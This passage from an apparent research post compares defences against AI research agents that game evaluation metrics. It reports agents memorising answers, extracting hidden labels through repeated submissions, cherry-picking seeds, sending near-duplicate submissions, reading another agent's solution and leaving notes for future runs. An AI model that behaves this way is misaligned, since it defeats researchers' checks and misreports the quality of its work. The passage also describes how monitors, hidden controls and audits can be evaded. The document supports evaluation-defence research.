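After that, the system had three criteria to meet, and it never met all three at once in 15 runs with more than 150 experiments. The agent kept trying and never checked whether the targets were compatible. Chandran and colleagues call this metric fixation. The trick with the clusters comes close to gaming, but the failure to question the targets is different, because the agent was doing exactly what the researchers had asked. An agent like this might never cheat on a variance check, but it might still run all 160 experiments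 on a metric stuck at 1.00 if nobody had told it to run that check.

### What each defence catches

Researchers have several ways to make gaming harder or easier to find. The table shows how far each one helps with the three relations.

| Defence | Honest failure | Degenerate metric caused by gaming | Gamed variance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring program the agent cannot edit | No help | Stops false scores, but not memorised answers | Stops noise added to the scoring, but not a weak baseline |
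| Fresh seeds | No help if the metric is stuck | No help with hard-coded answers | Exposes lucky results, but not a weak baseline or a biased task |
| Fresh test cases | Shows whether the tie persists | Exposes memorised answers | Exposes a task fitted to particular cases |
| Controls the agent did not choose | Expose an insensitive metric | Expose shared answers that lift the control too | Expose noise and, with a trusted baseline, a weakened one |
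| Review of the code and logs | Can find a bug | Can find hard-coded answers | Can find any of the three changes, if the reviewer looks in the right place |

Agents have found many ways around **a protected scoring program**, though it is a sensible minimum. The program was read-only both in the first Quran study, where Codex memorised answers, and in *BAITBENCH*. Wen, Qiu and colleagues went further in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, removing the correct labels from their agents' workspaces and scoring on a remote server. Some agents then worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Others trained with many seeds, kept the best-scoring model and used it to train the next one.

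Limiting submissions stopped these tactics only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work. A pipeline could also return less information. For instance, a variance check needs to report only pass or fail.

Protecting the scoring program from edits also stops the agent from repairing a metric that really is degenerate. Arcadia Impact's most successful agents invented their own harder tests. One compromise is to let an agent propose a new metric, which a person or a separate process must approve and freeze before the next run.

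Fresh seeds work best if the agent never sees them. They would immediately expose the best-of-ten trick, but they wouldn't expose a flaw that is the same in every run, such as looked-up answers or a baseline trained on five messages.

Fresh test cases catch more gaming. In *BAITBENCH*, the typical error on the two numerical tasks was 1.005 higher on the hidden test set than on the public one for runs judged as gaming, and 0.012 higher for the other runs. The judges had seen these gaps when they labeled the runs, so the figures confirm their consistency but are not independent evidence that the labels are correct.

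New cases also help to show whether conditions tied because the task was too easy or because the result was gamed. If the spam filters had memorised their answers, their scores would probably fall on new messages. If they still scored 1.00, the researcher would know that the task was too easy. This works only if the new messages lack the shortcut. Wen and colleagues found that tricks based on patterns in their mathematics and coding data still worked on mathematics problems from another source and on harder coding problems. They recommend trying a method on entirely new datasets.

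Telling an agent about the hidden cases does not always change its behaviour. A commenter on the Arcadia Impact post describes asking Claude to write an image-processing program and optimise for a hidden test set. Claude could make 20 submissions to a separate validation set, and the last 13 were the same algorithm with different seeds.

The best way to catch added noise is to use controls the agent did not choose. A researcher can slip in a copy of one condition under another name and a condition she knows is slightly worse. If the agent had added random noise, the two copies would still differ only by chance, but the worse condition would rarely score clearly worse.

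A weakened baseline needs a different control, a baseline run by someone other than the agent. Zhong and colleagues accepted a task into their main study only after reproducing the published result to within a set tolerance, so they knew what the baseline should score. For a task with no published result, the researcher could run a standard method herself with the same tuning budget. Neither control helps much with a biased task, because a good baseline may still lose on it.

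Controls are much less useful if the agent can identify them. In the second Quran study, a Codex run used a shared version-control database to read another agent's unfinished solution, and Claude Code twice saved notes for future runs in its long-term memory. The researchers discarded the affected runs and gave each new run a clean copy of the project, and a hidden control would need similar protection.

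**Review of the code and logs** can in principle address all three relations, and it is the main defence against a weak baseline or a biased task. Some checks are simple, such as writing a short program to count the six-digit verse numbers in the Quran study. Judging whether a baseline was tuned fairly takes much more work, and the reviewer has to know what to look for. On one of Arcadia Impact's tasks, each run produced a couple of hundred submissions. A researcher who knew the subject well reported that every agent had stayed focused, and only a later analysis revealed the agent that had been submitting near-copies.

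AI reviewers can read more, and they can intervene before a run ends. Siow and colleagues had one follow an agent's log as it grew and send corrections. In 60 runs, an average of 9.4 violations remained at the end, compared with 14.9 in matching runs without the reviewer. The reviewed runs had 328 fewer violations in total, but citations and misreported work accounted for 198 of that difference, so much of the improvement had little to do with experimental design. The system that counted violations used the same model and list of questions as the live reviewer, so the agents may have fixed what this reviewer tends to notice and left other faults in place.

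Combining defences looks more promising. After their pilot, Zhong and colleagues repaired the tasks' code and data splits, kept the test set away from the agent, had a second agent do the scoring and asked a third to look for gaming. They found no gaming in runs by four agents on 25 tasks. When the researchers tested auditors from three model families on the known cases from the pilot, the auditors caught every one, so they were not simply lenient. As in the Quran study, several things changed together, so the result does not show which of them is needed.

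Instructions are the easiest defence to add and seem to be among the weakest. In *BAITBENCH*, adding a rule against invalid shortcuts to the prompt lowered the rate of gaming by an average of 6.2 percentage points. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of this, with a drop of 24.4 points, while the rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro rose by 8.3. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no clear difference. Agents gamed 35 of 63 runs without this step and 40 of 71 with it. A pipeline that tells its agent to make sure the metric is informative, but doesn't check that it has, has little protection against any of the changes in the spam example.
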